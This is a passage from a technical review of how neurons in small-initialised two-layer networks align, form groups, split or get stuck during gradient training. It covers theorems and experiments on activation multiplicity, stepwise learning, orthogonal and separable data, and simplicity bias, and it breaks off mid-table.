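The definition also does not depend on the function's value at zero, which is 0.5 for sigmoid. That constant pushes all the output weights the same way, so it can affect how many neurons take each of the two orientations along the line, but not the line itself.

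For tiny weights, σ′(z) is approximately c z^(p−1) for some constant c, and an input weight obeys

dw/dt ≈ −(a c/n) Σ e_i (w · x_i)^(p−1) x_i.

A neuron keeps its direction when the right-hand side is parallel to w. Zhou and colleagues were able to count these directions in two cases.

The first is p = 1 with any number of inputs. The power is then zero, so w drops out of the sum and the only solutions are the direction of Σ e_i x_i and its opposite. At the start of training, e_i is −y_i, so these are the directions of v and −v.

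The second is a single input number with any p. An input weight then has two entries, a slope and a bias. If ρ is the slope divided by the bias, the condition becomes

Σ e_i (ρ x_i + 1)^(p−1) (x_i − ρ) = 0,

where x_i is now just the input number. This is a polynomial equation of degree p in ρ, so it has at most p real solutions. Each solution is a line through the origin with two orientations, which gives at most 2p directions. (A neuron with zero bias corresponds to an infinite ρ, but then the degree of the polynomial drops by one and the limit still holds.)

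Zhou and colleagues present this as an informal proposition, and it doesn't prove condensation. It counts the directions that the equation leaves unchanged at one moment, whether or not they attract neurons, and it doesn't show that neurons reach those directions before the loss falls. Zhou and colleagues argue that this happens because tiny weights change direction much faster than they grow. When p = 1, the exact solution supports this argument, for the same reason as with ReLU.

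The argument is weaker for p = 2. Both the turning speed and the relative growth rate are proportional to the output weight, so a neuron that starts ten times smaller turns and grows ten times more slowly. A neuron that starts twice as large as the others begins its rapid growth in half the time, and under gradient flow it may begin to fit the data while most of the others have turned only part of the way.

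### The experiments

In their main test, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with five inputs, 50 hidden neurons and one output on 80 points. The target was 3.5 times the sum of sin(5x_k + 1) over the five inputs, each drawn from the range −4 to 2. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.005, and they compared the input weights after 100 passes through the data. They also trained a network with one input and 100 hidden neurons, whose early output they could plot, on 40 points of a wavy curve.

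| Activation | p | Lines with five inputs | Early output with one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 1 | 1 | straight line |
| x tanh(x) | 2 | 2 | parabola |
| x² tanh(x) | 3 | 3 | cubic curve |

The last column follows from the approximation, since a sum of terms a (w · x)^p is a polynomial of degree p. Networks therefore begin by learning a linear function only when p = 1, although this is often said of all networks. In the five-input test, the other two functions with p = 1, sigmoid and softplus, gave one line with two orientations, as tanh did. Xu and colleagues also show one line for tanh and two for x tanh(x), in networks of 100 neurons that fit sin(x) from initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

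The six-layer test used a different activation function in each of its five hidden layers, which had 18 neurons each. Residual connections added each layer's input to its output. The input weights condensed on three lines in the first hidden layer, which used x² tanh(x), on two in the second, which used x tanh(x), and on one in each of the last three, which used sigmoid, tanh and softplus. Zhou and colleagues also report condensation in the same network without residual connections. The result suggests that a layer's own activation function determines the number of lines, as the leading-order equation predicts, since the layers above only change the factor that multiplies the sum.

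Simpler data gave fewer lines. When Zhou and colleagues replaced sin(5x_k + 1) with the slower sin(2x_k + 1), the x² tanh(x) network condensed in three directions. Two of these were opposite, so the network condensed on two lines instead of three. This count leaves out about 15 per cent of the neurons, whose input weights were less than a tenth as long as the others'. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, a two-layer network with the same activation condensed on a single line. They therefore treat 2p as a maximum, not a prediction for each data set. The maximum is hard to test by experiment because any smaller count is consistent with it.

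The evidence is also weaker than the number of heatmaps suggests. Zhou and colleagues report no error bars over random seeds, so a reader can't tell how often a repeat would give the same count. They show the layers of the six-layer network at different moments of a single run, between 900 and 1,400 passes through the data. They explain that the learning rate and other settings change how many steps the initial stage takes. They end that stage when the loss falls to 70 per cent of its starting value, which is a loose cutoff for a theory that treats the errors as unchanged. By then the typical error has shrunk by about 16 per cent, and the vector Σ e_i x_i may have changed direction.

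The optimiser is a more serious mismatch. The proofs assume gradient flow, but these runs all used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rates small to stay close to gradient flow, but Adam doesn't approach gradient flow as its steps shrink. With p = 1, the gradient for neuron k is a_k times a fixed vector parallel to v. Adam's division removes the differences in size between the entries, so they all move at about the same speed, and the neurons gather along the pattern of signs of v rather than along v. The neurons still lie along one line with two orientations, and a heatmap can't distinguish the two cases because it only compares neurons with one another.

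Adam may matter more when p is 2 or above, because it largely removes the disadvantage of neurons that start small. The clean blocks in the heatmaps for x tanh(x) may therefore be partly due to Adam. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent and several seeds would settle this.

### Several inputs and higher multiplicity

From these experiments, Zhou and colleagues conjecture that at most 2p directions appear for any number of inputs. They call the general case very difficult, because it amounts to counting the roots of a high-order polynomial in many variables. In the April 2026 version of their overview, Xu and colleagues still list theory only for the same two cases and say that experiments suggest the limit.

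*On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) proves, under an added assumption, that a simplified set of equations for three-layer networks has condensed solutions. Kumar and Haupt's *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* covers networks that are sums of separate parts, such as neurons with a squared ReLU. It shows that the weights of each part converge in direction to a stationary point of that part's correlation function, subject to a limit on length. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) extends this approach to deeper networks. Directional convergence results like these describe the directions the weights converge to, but they don't limit the number of directions to 2p.

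The case p = 2 needs only linear algebra. Let M be the matrix whose (j, k) entry is the average, over the examples, of the target times the j-th and k-th entries of the input. At leading order, dw/dt = a σ″(0) M w, so the directions that stay unchanged are the eigenvectors of M. With five inputs and a bias, the eigenvectors lie along six lines, more than the two that the conjecture allows.

But only two of the six attract neurons. If σ″(0) is positive, as it is for x tanh(x), a neuron turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue while its output weight is positive, and towards the one with the smallest eigenvalue while its output weight is negative. Barring ties, this gives two lines and four orientations, which agrees with both the conjecture and the experiment. In higher dimensions, the limit can therefore hold only for attracting directions, because the total number of roots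 exceeds it.

For p = 3 the limit fails even as a count of attracting directions. Take four inputs with three numbers each, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), all with target 1. With the constant 1 appended, every pair of inputs is at a right angle. Let c_i be the part of w that lies along input i, and let the activation be x² tanh(x), which is close to x³ near zero. The leading-order equation then splits into four separate ones,

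dc_i/dt = 6 a c_i².

While a is positive, the largest positive c_i grows fastest, so the neuron turns towards that input. While a is negative, the most negative c_i dominates, and the neuron turns away from that input. Random starting weights therefore send neurons towards four lines, one through each input. This gives eight orientations, but the conjecture allows only six. With d input numbers, one can choose d + 1 inputs at right angles to one another, and each of them attracts neurons, so for p = 3 the number of directions can grow with the dimension of the data. The 80 points in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues were not arranged this way, and their count of three lines still holds as an observation about that kind of data.

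## Proofs about the rest of training: whether groups of neurons persist, split or multiply

The alignment theorems apply while the neurons are still too small to affect the output. When a group of aligned neurons grows large enough to fit some of the data, the errors on those examples shrink, which changes the gradients for all the other neurons. The group may then stay together until training ends or break up, or new groups may form beside it. Which of these happens depends on the data, and proofs that cover the whole of training exist for only a few kinds of data.

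### Why the loss falls in steps

The equations for early training need only one change, which is to put the current errors e_i back in place of −y_i:

D(w) = −(1/n) Σ e_i x_i, summed over the active inputs

G(u) = −(1/n) Σ e_i ReLU(u · x_i).

If a group fits every example on which it is active, D is zero for its members and they stop moving. A small neuron that is active on other examples can still have a non-zero D. It turns towards an extremum of the new G and keeps growing exponentially, but the loss hardly changes until the neuron is large, which produces a plateau.

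Take three orthogonal inputs of length 1, with targets 3, 2 and 2, and two balanced neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A is active on inputs 1 and 2, and neuron B on inputs 2 and 3. Because the inputs are orthogonal, neither neuron can become active on a new input. If both neurons start with length 0.0001, training goes roughly as follows.

| Time | Errors | Neuron A | Neuron B | Loss |
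|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7.7 | −3, −2, −2 | grows along (3, 2, 0) | grows along (0, 1, 1) | 2.83 |
| 7.7 to 10.6 | 0, 0, −2 | at rest | turns to (0, 0, 1) and grows | 0.67 |
| after 10.6 | 0, 0, 0 | at rest | at rest | 0 |

A grows faster because its targets are larger, and it fits inputs 1 and 2 together. That removes the pull of input 2 on B, so B turns by about 45°. B has already grown from 0.0001 to about 0.14 during the first plateau, so its second wait is much shorter than its first. The plateaus lengthen in proportion to ln(1/λ), where λ is the initial scale, while the drops take about the same time whatever λ is, so smaller initial weights make the steps sharper.

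*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this picture into a general procedure for two-layer networks. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. The utility of a dormant neuron is the average, over the data, of its output times the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons have not fitted. For a balanced ReLU neuron this is G, up to a constant factor and the sign of the output weight. Each dormant neuron follows gradient ascent on its own utility until one reaches length 1. That neuron joins the active set, the active neurons jointly reduce the loss until they settle, and the procedure repeats with the new residual. An active neuron can also become dormant again if the joint adjustment shrinks it to near zero.

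The procedure assumes that dormant neurons don't affect one another, that the active neurons settle before the next one joins, and that only one joins at a time. It also needs an activation function that is zero at zero, so it covers ReLU and tanh but not sigmoid. It predicts the order, time and size of each drop, and how much longer plateaus last at higher multiplicity. On the scale Kunin and colleagues use, a ReLU or tanh neuron that starts at length 0.0001 has to accumulate about 9.2 units of utility. A neuron with the activation x tanh(x), which has multiplicity 2, needs about 10,000 from the same starting length.

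Kunin and colleagues proved only for diagonal linear networks that the procedure matches gradient flow as the initial weights go to zero. These networks multiply each input by its own product of two weights and add up the results, with no activation function. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they conjecture the match and support it with experiments. They list a general proof as an open problem and acknowledge that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepwise.

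Stepwise learning also doesn't require condensation. Kunin and colleagues trained 18 neurons with a squared activation function on addition modulo 20, encoding the numbers as shifted copies of a pattern made of three cosine waves. The network learned the waves one at a time, from strongest to weakest, as the procedure predicts. The neurons formed groups by frequency, but neurons in the same group had different phases, so their weight vectors pointed in different directions.

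### Stopping points copied from narrower networks

During a plateau, the weights are close to a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the example, the first plateau is near the point where all weights are zero, and the second is near a point where A has its final weights and B's weights are zero. Both points are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A network with only neuron A would converge to the second point.

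Wide networks have many critical points of this kind. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the loss of a network has, among its critical points, copies of all the critical points of every narrower network. The construction takes one neuron with input weight w and output weight a and replaces it by two neurons that both have input weight w. Their output weights are δa and (1 − δ)a, for any number δ. The network computes the same function as before, so the errors don't change. For the first of the two neurons, the derivatives of the loss are

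(1/n) Σ e_i σ(w · x_i) and (δa/n) Σ e_i σ′(w · x_i) x_i.

For the first neuron, the derivative with respect to the output weight is the same as the original neuron's, and the derivative with respect to the input weight is δ times the original. Both original derivatives were zero, so the new ones are too, and the same holds for the second neuron. Since δ can take any value, a single critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points in the wider one. A longer paper, *Embedding Principle* (2021), repeats the step to add any number of neurons, and the result holds for any data, loss function and activation function. With the logistic loss, however, the weights usually grow for ever, so there may be no finite critical point to copy.

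The copies are condensed by construction, since the two neurons share a direction. The principle guarantees that a wide network has condensed stopping points, including some that fit the data perfectly if a narrow network can. It doesn't imply that training will end at one, because it describes individual points in the space of weights and not the path training takes from its starting point. The wide network also has critical points that aren't copies, including the unaligned perfect fits to a linear target mentioned earlier. Two ReLU neurons pointing along u and −u, with opposite output weights, add up to a linear function of u · x. Tsikouras and colleagues combined such pairs to place every neuron at any chosen angle between 0° and 90° from the direction it would take in a condensed network.

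A minimum of a narrow network can become a saddle when it is copied into a wider one, because the two neurons that replace a single neuron can move apart. A network that starts exactly at such a point stays there, but random initial weights almost never put it there. Only a proof that follows the path from small random weights can show whether training approaches a condensed point and whether it then leaves.

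### When a group holds together

For ReLU, one short calculation explains most of the cases below. If neurons j and k are active on the same inputs, they have the same D, however the errors change. Then

d/dt (a_j a_k − w_j · w_k) = a_k (w_j · D) + a_j (w_k · D) − a_j (D · w_k) − a_k (w_j · D) = 0.

So a_j a_k − w_j · w_k is constant, which generalises the rule that a² − ‖w‖² is constant for a single neuron. If both neurons are balanced and their output weights have the same sign, the constant equals r_j r_k (1 − cos θ), where r_j and r_k are the lengths of w_j and w_k, and θ is the angle between them. If both neurons grow a hundredfold, a small θ shrinks about a hundredfold. The neurons in the group may change direction together while this happens.

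Members of such a group can therefore spread apart only if they shrink. A growing group can split only if the plane w · x_i = 0 for some training input x_i passes between its members, so that some are active on that input and others are not. Ruling this out is the difficult part of the proofs.

The calculation also shows how tight a group becomes. With squared loss, the neurons stop growing once they fit the data, so the angle stops shrinking at a small value roughly proportional to λ. With logistic loss, the neurons can reduce the loss further by growing, so their lengths increase without limit and the angle tends to zero.

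### Orthogonally separable data

*The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) studies classification with labels 1 and −1. It assumes the data are orthogonally separable. This is the condition Min and colleagues used for fast alignment, loosened to allow inputs with different labels to be at exactly a right angle. For such data, G has exactly one extremal direction for each sign of the output weight. Every neuron that stays alive ends up active on all the examples of one class and on none of the strictly separated examples of the other.

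Phuong and Lampert prove that the neurons keep these activation patterns for the rest of training. So on the training data, the network acts as two linear networks, one trained on the positive examples and one on the negative, plus dead neurons that don't change. Earlier theorems describe the result of training each linear network.

As training time goes to infinity, all the neurons in a group converge to one direction, the max-margin direction of their class. For the positive class, this is the direction of the shortest vector w with w · x_i ≥ 1 for every positive example. The result holds for any width p and small, balanced initial weights, with probability at least 1 − 1/2^p, which is a lower bound on the chance that at least one neuron survives. It also assumes that the examples closest to the margin in each class span the whole input space.

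The final direction usually differs from the one the neurons took at first. Early in training, D is proportional to the class average, so an example that appears twice counts twice. Later, the logistic loss gives less and less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, and the hardest examples determine the direction. If a class consists of (1, 0) twice and (0.6, 0.8) once, its average lies at 17°, but its max-margin direction is at 27°. The group turns by about 10° without breaking up. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) also describes this sequence on orthogonally separable data, with neurons gathering near the class averages and aligning with the max-margin directions in the limit. Convergence is slow because the squared length of the weights grows only like the logarithm of time.

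Phuong and Lampert tested the result with 100 neurons and 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using SGD instead of gradient flow and multiplying the initial weights by 0.05. After 500 passes through the data, the matrix of input weights had rank two, so all the weight vectors lay in one plane. They also clustered along two lines within that plane, and most had a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted direction. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, so individual neurons could still point well away from the predicted direction.

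### Symmetric, linearly separable data

Data are linearly separable if a single plane divides the two classes. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, add a symmetry condition: for every input x with label 1, the data also include −x with label −1. Their activation function is leaky ReLU, with a slope α between 0 and 1 on the negative side. For this function σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z, so each pair of opposite inputs contributes a linear term to G. All the neurons therefore align with the same vector or its opposite, as in a tanh network.

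The proof then applies the copying construction of the embedding principle to whole training paths. Lyu and colleagues take a network with two neurons, one for each orientation, and divide each neuron among several neurons of a wide network, scaling the input and output weights of each copy by the same factor. If the wide network starts exactly in such a configuration, it follows the two-neuron network throughout training. After alignment from tiny random weights, it is only close to such a configuration, but Lyu and colleagues show that at any fixed time after the neurons have grown, the gap disappears as the initial weights go to zero.

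This does not settle the end of training, because for any given initial scale, however small, the wide network might drift away from the two-neuron path after a very long time. Lyu and colleagues resolve this by proving that a network already near the best possible margin stays near it and converges to a solution with the same margin. The margin is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) when the vector of all weights is rescaled to length 1. The trained network has two groups of neurons pointing in opposite directions, which together compute the max-margin linear classifier. This happens with probability 1 − 2^−(m−1), the chance that the random initialisation includes neurons of both orientations.

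Without symmetry, persistence can lead to a worse solution. Lyu and colleagues prove that adding three suitable points to any linearly separable data set makes a network trained from small weights converge to a single effective leaky ReLU neuron. One point lies far out along the max-margin direction and pulls all the neurons that way. The other two have label 1 and lie close to the boundary on its positive side, far apart from each other. A network with neurons in several directions could achieve a larger margin, but the group never splits.

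### One target neuron

Regression is harder to analyse than classification. In the classification problems above, the network separates the classes once its neurons have aligned, and general theorems about the logistic loss cover much of the remaining training. With squared loss, most of the fitting happens after alignment, and the starting point affects which solution training finds.

Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, analyse data produced by one target neuron, y_i = ReLU(v · x_i). Every input is less than 45° from v, so all the targets are positive and any two inputs are less than 90° apart. The early phase proceeds as in the first two-input example for ReLU and leaves a single group of live neurons.

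The group then has to turn as it grows. For example, if the inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and v has length 1 and lies at 40°, the targets are about 0.77 and 0.97. The neurons therefore first gather at 30° and then move 10° towards v while the loss falls. Chistikov and colleagues prove that, for any width and any number of input dimensions above one, the group stays together as it turns. They find a region that the group's combined weight vector can't leave and show that, within it, the angles between the members never increase. Once the group's weights are no longer close to zero, the loss falls exponentially to zero.

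For a fixed λ, the angles generally don't reach zero, as the calculation above predicts. The group therefore doesn't strictly meet the definition by Xu, Lin and colleagues, which requires the angular diameter to go to zero as training time goes to infinity. The diameter goes to zero only if λ does too, and then every surviving neuron points along v. The theorem's upper limit on λ shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. Chistikov and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments with much larger initial weights, ordinary step sizes and angles spread around 45°.

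Chistikov and colleagues also show that, for some of these data sets, gradient flow from vanishing weights ends with one direction even though a perfect fit with two directions has a smaller total squared weight than any perfect fit with one. They give an exact condition on the angles between the inputs for when this happens. These cases contradict the common explanation that training finds simple networks because it favours the smallest weights. In this setting, the number of directions describes the outcome better than the size of the weights does. However, they also cite a counterexample by Timor, Vardi and Shamir, in which ReLU networks with several outputs show no bias towards weight matrices of low rank.

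Tsikouras and colleagues' theorem on SGD with a linear target also covers the growth phase. Aligned neurons of one sign behave like a single neuron whose total amplitude P follows dP/dt ∝ P(β − P), where β is the size of the target. While P is below half its final value, a restoring force keeps each neuron close to the direction it aligned with. After that the force weakens, and may reverse slightly if P overshoots, so the proof instead bounds the total drift that can build up before the network fits the target. The guarantee doesn't cover training after that point.

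The target fixes the total amplitude of each group, and Tsikouras and colleagues prove that the initial weights determine how the neurons in the group divide it. Let q be the component of neuron k's initial input weight along the direction it will take. During alignment, |a_k| + q grows at the same rate for every neuron, so each neuron's share of the final amplitude is proportional to the initial value of (|a_k| + q)². For example, if two neurons have input weights of the same length and both start with |a_k| = ‖w_k‖, but one already points in the final direction and the other is perpendicular to that direction, the first ends with four times the amplitude of the second. The shares don't affect the function the network computes, because the neurons in a group act as a single neuron.

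Tsikouras and colleagues ran 20 trials in 20 dimensions at each of widths 4, 16 and 64, starting all neurons with equal amplitude. Alignment came before fitting in every run. The typical error in a neuron's predicted share was about 9 per cent or less at each width, and the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948.

### Orthogonal inputs

With orthogonal inputs, several groups of neurons can form and fit the data one after another. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) gave the first complete proof of this for regression in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*. They assume that, at initialisation, at least one neuron with positive output weight is active on every input with a positive target, and at least one with negative output weight is active on every input with a negative target.

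Suppose four such inputs have targets 4, 3, −2 and −1.5. All the neurons align first. Those that are active on both positive examples and have positive output weights then grow at rate 1.25 and fit 4 and 3 together, removing 80 per cent of the loss. The negative group grows at half that rate, so it takes about twice as long to fit −2 and −1.5, and the loss plateaus in between. The trained network has two effective neurons. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, it also has the smallest total squared weight of any network that fits the data perfectly. Half of that total is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 10.5 for a network that uses a separate neuron for each example.

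Boursier and colleagues expected the preference for small weights to extend beyond orthogonal data, but the result of Chistikov and colleagues counts against this. Boursier and colleagues also start from an assumption that requires the width to grow exponentially with the number of examples, because with 20 positive targets, a random neuron has about a one in two million chance of having a positive output weight and being active on all 20 inputs.

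*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* removes this requirement. A width of order log n is enough for each of the n examples to have at least one neuron that can fit it, which means somewhat more than 16 neurons for 100 examples. No single neuron is likely to cover all the positive examples, so the network has to fit them with several overlapping neurons, like A and B in the opening example.

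The theorem describes the limit of vanishing initial weights, after rescaling time by ln(1/λ). In that limit, the weights jump from one saddle to the next, and one new neuron becomes active at each jump. The new neuron fits all the examples it can still influence and then stops. A short algorithm computes the order and times of the jumps from the data and the initial weights, without training the network. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 training examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted.

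Two effects make this proof harder than the earlier one. A neuron keeps its growth from previous plateaus, so the order of the jumps depends on the whole history. A newly active neuron may also overlap with examples that others have already fitted, and the proof has to show that this doesn't undo the fit.

Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign, so about log n neurons fit nearly all of them. The resulting network no longer has the smallest possible weights, but if every target is 1 or −1, its total squared weight is at most five times the minimum, with high probability when there are many examples of both signs.

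When the width is much larger than log n, the final network is simple because most neurons remain near zero and only a few contribute substantially to the output. The theorem assumes that no two neurons start with the same pattern of relevant active inputs, so none merge as they do in the condensed networks above. The researchers expect neurons with identical patterns to form groups and act as one, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

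### Two target neurons

In the cases so far, groups persist or new ones join them. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* contains a complete proof of a split. The target is ReLU(v₁ · x) + ReLU(v₂ · x), where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at most 90° apart. The network also has two ReLU neurons, with output weights fixed at 1, and the inputs are normally distributed. The inputs cover every direction, so some always fall between the two neurons' activation boundaries, and the rule that kept groups together no longer applies.

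From small weights, both neurons first turn towards the bisector of v₁ and v₂, the best direction for a single neuron. They then grow until their combined length is best for a single neuron, which is about 1.51 when the target neurons are at a right angle. As the embedding principle describes, this point is a critical point of a one-neuron network with its neuron split into two. It is a saddle in the two-neuron network, and the loss falls if the neurons move apart.

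Near the saddle, a small difference between the neurons along v₁ − v₂ grows exponentially, at a rate of about 0.6 when the target neurons are at a right angle. Differences out of the plane of v₁ and v₂ grow half as fast. One neuron eventually moves to v₁ and the other to v₂. The proof lists every critical point at which both neurons are non-zero and shows that each is either a perfect fit or a saddle. Gradient flow reaches a perfect fit from almost every starting point, at any initial scale.

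How long the neurons stay together depends on how much they differ at the start. With random initial weights of a given size, the difference along v₁ − v₂ is only one of d components, so the waiting time grows by about half the logarithm of d. The exact estimate needs further conditions, including that the neurons start on opposite sides of the bisector, which random weights satisfy with a probability that doesn't shrink as d grows. In experiments with five random starts per setting, the time until the neurons separated grew roughly as log d, while the time from separation to a perfect fit hardly changed. The proof covers a network with as many neurons as its target, so it doesn't establish how a group of a hundred neurons would divide between v₁ and v₂.

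## Proofs that condensation can stop a network fitting its data

In the two-neuron proof, the group could split because the inputs covered every direction. A finite data set leaves gaps between input directions. A group may then stay together even though neurons in two directions would fit the data perfectly. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens at any width for data sets of only three points.

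### Three points that a wide network fails to fit

Each input is a single number with the constant 1 appended. The three inputs lie near −1, 0 and 1 and their targets near 1, 0 and 1, so the points form a V. The theorem allows each input and target to differ from these values by up to about a sixth. For small enough initial weights, gradient flow converges to the least-squares line for the three points, which cannot fit them all.

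Boursier and Flammarion also trained a network of 200,000 neurons on a lopsided V that lies slightly outside the theorem's conditions. After two million steps of gradient descent from an initial scale of λ = 0.001, the network also converged to the least-squares line.

| Input | Target | Least-squares prediction | Target minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.67 | −0.57 |
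| 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The loss on this line is about 0.088, compared with 0.31 for a network that outputs zero. Two neurons could bring the loss to zero. One would be inactive at −0.75 and rise through the other two points, and the other would be active only at −0.75.

The problem starts during alignment, when every live neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the y_i x_i, which lies at 111° for the data in the table. This happens because, as in the earlier two-input example, all the targets are positive and every pair of inputs has a positive dot product. About 62 per cent of randomly oriented neurons are active on at least one of the three inputs. Roughly 62,000 of the 200,000 neurons are live and have positive output weights, and these end up acting as a single neuron. Meanwhile, the neurons with negative output weights shrink.

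The group then grows, slowly at first and later fast. Its members are active on all three inputs, where ReLU acts as the identity, so the group performs linear regression. Its direction turns from 111° to about 95°, which moves its kink from 2.6 to about 10.5, far to the right of the data. The fast growth is short compared with the slow phase before it, so the members don't have time to separate and the neurons with negative output weights don't have time to grow.

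When the group reaches the least-squares line, no other neuron can improve the fit. Write r_i for the target minus the prediction. On the least-squares line, the sum of the r_i x_i is zero, so a neuron active on all three inputs has no gradient. Suppose instead that a small neuron with direction u is active only on the two left-hand inputs. Its value of G is then

(1/3)(r₁ u · x₁ + r₂ u · x₂) = −(1/3) r₃ u · x₃.

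This is positive because r₃ is positive and u · x₃ is negative. The same argument works for every other neuron that is active on only some of the inputs. Such a neuron would grow and reduce the loss if its output weight were positive, but alignment has already moved all the live neurons with positive output weights into the group. Live neurons with negative output weights shrink, and dead neurons get no gradient.

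To show that training ends here, Boursier and Flammarion use a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which gives a lower bound on the size of the gradient in terms of how far the loss is above its final value. The loss therefore approaches that value exponentially fast, and the weights move only a short distance.

### Why more neurons do not help

Adding neurons covers the possible starting directions more densely but does not change how long each neuron takes to align. As in the early-alignment theorem, each neuron starts with weights of size λ/√m, so the m neurons together start with an output of order λ² for any m. The threshold for λ does not depend on the width either. Adding neurons without making each one smaller would raise λ and eventually take the network outside the range that the theorem covers.

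Extra width does help in some other problems. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies networks that learn from a target network, and reports that gradient flow often got trapped when the two networks had the same number of neurons. When the learning network had one extra neuron, nearly all runs reached zero loss. In the three-point example, however, an extra neuron either joins the existing group or contributes nothing.

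### Balance between the two layers

The theorem assumes that |a_k| is at least ‖w_k‖ at the start, which fixes the sign of every output weight. If some input weights start larger than their output weights, a neuron's output weight can change from negative to positive during alignment. According to Boursier and Flammarion, a wide enough network then keeps neurons with positive output weights in every direction, and training fits the three points.

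This remedy did not work on a harder problem. Boursier and Flammarion took 40 inputs between −1 and 1 and computed the targets with a network of eight neurons, following an example by Lawrence Stewart and colleagues. They drew the input and output weights independently, as practitioners usually do. During training, the network was equivalent to one neuron, then four and finally five. It missed two small bumps in the target because, once it had learned the larger features, no neurons were left in the narrow sectors that could produce the bumps.

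The balance also affects whether training ends at a local minimum or a saddle. In the three-point example, the endpoint is a local minimum if |a_k| is strictly larger than ‖w_k‖ for every neuron. If the two are equal, some neurons can shrink to zero, which makes the endpoint a saddle. A tiny push to one of those neurons in the right direction would lower the loss, but gradient flow never produces one.

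### Theorems about infinitely wide networks

The result seems to contradict a well-known theorem in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018). Chizat and Bach treat an infinitely wide network as a continuous distribution of neurons and prove that if gradient flow on this distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum. Their conditions include a form of homogeneity (for example, a neuron's output doubles when its output weight doubles) and an initial distribution that is spread widely enough.

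The argument depends on having neurons in every direction. At any point that is not a global minimum, adding a small neuron in some direction would lower the loss. If the cloud still contains neurons near that direction, they grow, and training leaves that point. With a differentiable activation function, a cloud that covers every direction at the start continues to do so.

This last step fails for ReLU with finitely many examples. A neuron just inside the edge of the dead region doesn't move, while a neuron just outside turns away at a definite speed, so a gap opens between them. With a smooth activation function, the speed would change gradually across the edge, and some neurons would remain in between. A theorem by Stephan Wojtowytsch covers ReLU by assuming infinitely many examples, which also removes the sudden change. Boursier and Flammarion's example therefore contradicts neither theorem,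 but it shows that their seemingly technical conditions are needed.

With leaky ReLU, no neuron is dead, and some turn so slowly that an infinitely wide network keeps neurons pointing in every direction and fits the three points. But a network of any fixed width fails to fit them if its initial weights are small enough. A guarantee for infinite width may therefore be of little use for predicting whether a particular network will fit its data, and Chizat and Bach acknowledge that their theorem gives no estimate of the width required.

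### More data, fewer directions

This example has only three data points. In a later paper, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, Boursier and Flammarion argue that larger data sets make this kind of failure more likely.

The paper bounds how fast D(w), and with it G, approaches its average over the data distribution as the number of samples n grows. For inputs with d entries, there are at most about nᵈ sectors, few enough to bound the error in all of them at once. The largest error over all directions is of order √(d log n / n), multiplied by the typical size of y_i x_i. Once n exceeds a multiple of d log d, every extremal vector of the sample is close to an extremal vector of the whole distribution. A symmetric distribution, in which x and −x are equally likely, has one extremal direction if the target is a single ReLU neuron and two if it is linear. The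 researchers conjecture that other small target networks also give few directions.

They follow training to the end for a linear target with noise,

y_i = v · x_i + noise.

By symmetry, the half of the distribution on which a neuron is active contributes exactly half of the total average, and the noise averages to zero. If the entries of x are uncorrelated with variance 1, D(w) is therefore close to v/2 for every w. Neurons with positive output weights gather near v and the rest near −v.

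The sample version of D(w) differs from v/2 by at most about √(d² log n / n). The proof works only if this error is too small to change which inputs activate a neuron. The theorem therefore assumes that |v · x| always exceeds a constant times ‖x‖/√d, so that no input is nearly perpendicular to v. The error then has to be smaller than about 1/√d, which requires n to be of order d³ log d.

Above that threshold, the positive group is active on exactly the examples with v · x_i > 0, and the negative group on the others. Each group performs ordinary least squares on its own half of the data, and the network converges to

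f(x) = ReLU(b₊ · x) − ReLU(−b₋ · x),

where b₊ and b₋ are the two least-squares solutions. Both estimate v, so the function is nearly linear. It has only 2d adjustable numbers, ten when d = 5, and can't match thousands of noisy labels however wide the network is. Tsikouras and colleagues also found neurons gathering in two opposite directions, but their linear target had no noise, so two directions were enough to fit it.

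The theorem holds with probability approaching 1 as n and m grow. It requires an initial scale of order 1/d or smaller and output weights at least twice as large as the input weights, which ensures that every neuron aligns in time. The researchers call the condition on v · x "quite restrictive". Normally distributed inputs violate it, because some of them are always nearly perpendicular to v.

### The experiments

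The experiments in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* drop both assumptions. The researchers trained a network with 10,000 neurons on normally distributed inputs with noise of variance 0.09, using eight million steps of SGD with 32 examples per step. The table gives the approximate number of training examples at which the network stopped fitting every label, and the number at which it came close to the best possible predictor.

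| Target | d | Stops fitting every label | Close to the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 5 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| linear | 10 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| five ReLU neurons | 5 | 2,000 | 17,000 |

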